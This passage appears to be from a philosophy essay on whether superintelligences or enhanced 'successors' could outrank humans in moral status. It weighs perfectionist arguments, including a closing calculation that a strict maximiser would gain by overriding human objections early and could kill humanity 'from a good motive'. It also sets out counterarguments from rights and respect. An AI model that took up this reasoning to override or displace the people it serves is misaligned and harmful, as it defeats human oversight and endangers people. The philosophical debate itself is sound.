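McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about strengthening capacities we already have, but thinks enhancement might also produce new ones. Self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged from improvements in capacities that other animals share. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. They might have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe we have. They might also be able to experience other individuals'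 mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could be a better basis for morality than empathy. McMahan finds the idea of a single threshold, with humans safely above it and animals below, "too congenial to be true".

He uses deliberately rough figures to show what higher standing might involve. Suppose we all agree that killing one innocent person is permissible only when nothing else would save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. If supra-persons had higher standing, it might be permissible to kill one of us to save 900 of them, while killing one of them might be permissible only to save 1,100 or even 2,000 of us.

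McMahan accepts that these speculations prove nothing, but under his figures humans would keep a great deal of protection. A supra-person would count for between slightly more than one human and two. It would be wrong to kill a human to save a hundred supra-persons, let alone to give them some smaller benefit. Humans would not lose standing just because other beings had a higher one. We would be in much more danger if supra-persons treated us as we treat animals. McMahan observes that most people will kill an animal for a slightly more enjoyable meal, which he does not think is defensible.

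Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is also sympathetic to the idea that technology could create beings with a higher status than ours. In this reply to Nicholas Agar, he disputes only Agar's further claim that creating them would be wrong. Elsewhere he warns against choosing a theory of moral status because it keeps us at the top. Such a theory might be better for us, but this is no evidence that it is true. He adds that even a theory that gave everyone equal status could require us to give enhanced beings more, if their interests were stronger or more numerous.

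Douglas's warning seems right, but it doesn't refute Buchanan, who has a reason for the threshold besides our convenience. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a more direct objection. Capacities such as autonomy come in degrees, so anyone who puts the threshold at level 5 has to explain why it isn't at 4 or 6. The paper argues that nobody has a good explanation. It concludes that crossing a threshold can make only a moderate difference to a being's standing, and that any large difference must depend on how far apart two beings' capacities are.

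On this view, if a three-year-old child is just above the threshold and a dolphin just below it, the child's interests may count for only somewhat more than the dolphin's. If all persons are equal, an adult's interests can't count for much more than the dolphin's either. So people who rely on a threshold to claim equality with successors may have to treat dolphins and great apes far better than they do now. The burden of doing so is hardly a reason to reject the threshold.

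### From ranking to action

Even if successors count for more, we still need to know what anyone may do about it. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong criticise three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. All three endorse general principles that could lead us to give human interests far less priority, but recommend fairly conservative policies. Someone who accepts such a principle needs to explain why the radical conclusion doesn't follow, and perfectionists can offer several explanations.

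According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strictly maximising perfectionism could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for people with a great deal. If the theory also covers superior beings, it could require sacrificing humans for them. The encyclopedia finds one virtue in such sacrifices, that the victims would be contributing to a goal they ought to share. But that could console only victims who already accepted the theory.

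A more relaxed version lets individuals favour their own perfection over everyone else's to some reasonable degree. Humans could then refuse to give up their lives for more excellent successors. However, successors would have the same permission, which, according to the encyclopedia, seems to allow people to harm others for the sake of their own development. The relaxed version could therefore leave us less safe than the strict one. A successor might take our farmland to develop its talents even if this slightly reduced total excellence, which strict maximising would forbid.

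Perfectionists can instead accept the constraint that whoever promotes excellence must respect each being's capacity for it. One argument for this constraint is that some perfectionist goods depend on respect. For example, you can't have a real friendship with someone you treat as a tool. This explains why successors would have to respect their friends, but not why they would have to respect us. Slave owners had friends, and many were devoted to their families, yet they didn't respect the people they enslaved.

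A better argument is that the capacity for excellence deserves respect wherever it is found. A human who can reach an excellence of 10 has this capacity, just as a successor who can reach 60 does. A superintelligence that accepted this principle could use spare energy to build successors, but it couldn't kill a woman or take the food she lives on. It might not have to leave room for her future grandchildren, though, because people who don't yet exist have no capacities to respect.

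Rawls noted that a theory can also treat perfection as only one principle among several. How well this protects humans depends on what can override the other principles, such as a ban on killing the innocent. Many people who would kill one person to save a thousand others would not kill anyone to save a thousand paintings. If they are right, saving enough lives can override the ban even though no amount of art or mathematics can.

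### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates going extinct, the process in which the last humans die, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. On some views, only the process can be bad, so humanity's end would not be bad if, as in Bramble's example, a generation chose to be the last. On other views, being extinct is a further loss, because there would be no more happiness, science or art. Parfit thought that the difference between a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of humanity and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent catastrophe, because the death of the last one per cent would end everything humanity might still have done.

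The replacement argument mainly concerns the state of being extinct rather than the process of going extinct. If successors carried on with science and art, the death of the last one per cent of humanity might be a much smaller loss to the future than Parfit feared. But successors would not make death any less bad for the people who died. Someone could accept that a world of successors would be better than ours and still deny that there is any acceptable way to bring it about.

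People who want humanity to end usually accept this. David Benatar, whom Torres discusses, thinks it would be better if there were no more humans, because existence always involves suffering. But he distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first. A perfectionist who favours successors can make the same distinction. A strict maximiser can't make it in principle, because they add the deaths and the later achievements into one total. They could prefer a peaceful ending only because killing people would waste some of the excellence those people could still achieve.

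### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from translated messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander still thinks we should defeat them if we could, perhaps with a computer virus, and bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He doesn't think this makes us speciesists, any more than it was racist of Native Americans to object to colonists wiping them out.

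He gives two reasons. One is that the basic rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is superior. The other is that if the aliens want to kill us, they are less superior than they think.

Humans could appeal to self-defence even if the aliens had no faults. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post imagines a mutation that turns cows into brilliant conspirators who plan to swap places with us in the food chain. The reader thinks we would be justified in wiping them out. Most people would probably agree that we could at least defend ourselves, even though the cows have a legitimate grievance and may be cleverer than we are. But if both sides may defend themselves, self-defence gives a superintelligence no reason to support one over the other. Which side it should support depends partly on whether exterminating humanity would make the aliens, or successors like them, less excellent.

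### Virtue as an excellence

Hurka counts virtue among the best things, alongside pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He explains virtue in terms of the other goods. If knowledge is good, then loving knowledge for its own sake is good too, and this includes wanting people to have it, helping them get it and being pleased when they do. Like Moore, he thinks it is bad to hate what is good. Beings who killed billions of people capable of knowledge and friendship would seem not to love those goods, or to love them only in their own kind.

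Even so, this might not make the killers less excellent than their victims. Virtue is only one of Hurka's five goods, and he also thinks that an attitude is always less good or less bad than the thing it is directed at. If you spend hours finding a present that delights a friend, your kindness is good, but your friend's delight is better. Suppose the excellence of all humans is worth 1,000 points. On Hurka's principle, a superintelligence's contempt for it would subtract fewer than 1,000. If it replaced us with successors worth 5,000 points, the world would gain 5,000, lose 1,000 with the humans and lose less than another 1,000 because of the contempt. The net gain would be more than 3,000. (If a million successors shared the contempt, it might count for much more, because the principle compares each attitude with its object separately.)

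A perfectionist could give virtue a larger role. *Value Theory* mentions the claim that pleasure is good only if the person who feels it is morally virtuous. Applied to knowledge and achievement, this condition would make the aliens' brilliance worthless. That is hard to believe, since people still consider Caravaggio's paintings an achievement even though he killed a man. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* argues against Hurka for the Aristotelian view that virtue has a different kind of value from the one consequentialists assign to outcomes, and in some sense a greater one. If so, a perfectionist might deny that our successors' theorems could make up for the vice of those who killed us.

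The more virtue matters, the stronger the case for successors designed without our cruelty. Such successors would presumably refuse to kill us, but a superintelligence could remove humanity first and then create gentle successors who had harmed nobody. An objection based on virtue would then count against the superintelligence but not against the successors.

A superintelligence that maximised excellence could also deny that it felt any contempt for us. Pinsent discusses a principle, which he finds in the work of Hurka and others, that our attitudes and actions should be in proportion to the value of what they respond to. If a human has an excellence of 10 and a successor 60, a virtuous being should love the successor six times as much, but it could still love the human. If maximising excellence is right, killing us out of love for excellence would be the right act done from a good motive,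 and a consistent maximiser would see it as virtuous even if it regretted our deaths.

This reply shows that we need a separate reason to think exterminating people is wrong before we can argue from virtue that it makes someone less excellent. Alexander has such a reason, because he believes the aliens would be violating our basic rights. On his view, their readiness to do so would be a defect. He also says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

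One could also challenge the maximiser's reply by rejecting the proportionality principle. Glen Pettigrove does so in a paper that Pinsent, commenting on it, calls a powerful attack. Ordinary love doesn't seem proportionate. A father with one gifted child and one ordinary child isn't failing in virtue if he loves them equally, and he would be a terrible father if he gave up the ordinary child to have another gifted one. If love of what is good can be like this, a superintelligence could recognise that successors were more excellent and still refuse to trade us for them. A maximiser might answer that parental love is only a useful habit, but would then have to explain why the habit seems so admirable.

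### What it would cost to keep humans

Keeping humans would eventually use very little of their successors' resources. The Sun shines in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius *r* of 6,371 kilometres. It therefore receives π*r*²/(4π*d*²) of the Sun's output, which is about 0.45 billionths, or the equivalent of 45 cents out of a billion dollars.

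So successors could use almost all of the Sun's energy and leave the Earth exactly as bright as it is now. Torres reports an estimate that there could be 10⁴⁵ digital people per century in our galaxy. The size of that population matters to the case for displacing eight billion humans only if they are in the way. The relevant comparison is between a galaxy full of successors with humans on one planet and the same galaxy without the humans. Successors would give up more by leaving us the Earth's matter than by leaving us its sunlight, since the Earth contains about half the material in the four inner planets. But we live on the surface and don't need most of what is underneath.

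Our sunlight is such a small share of the Sun's energy that quite a weak principle would be enough to protect us. If a superintelligence gave our survival even a billionth of the weight it gave to everything successors could do with the Sun's energy, it would leave us that sunlight.

A strict maximiser would still count the loss. If humans yield 10 points of excellence per unit of resource and successors yield 1,000, every unit we use means 990 fewer points. Even though this loss is a tiny fraction of the total, the maximiser would have a reason to prevent it, just as a man who wanted as much money as possible would have a reason to pick up the 45 cents. It would spare us only if removing us would lose more than it gained, or if we contributed something else, such as variety, worth at least as much as what successors could do with our share.

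Successors could lose more from delay than from leaving us our sunlight. The Sun should keep shining for about another five billion years, and the Earth receives 0.45 billionths of its light. By leaving us that light for the rest of the Sun's life, the successors would give up the equivalent of a little over two years of the Sun's full output. If consulting humans and respecting their objections delayed the successors' use of the Sun by fifty years, they would lose over twenty times as much. A strict maximiser would therefore have a stronger reason to override us at the beginning, when we might slow it down, than to take our sunlight later.
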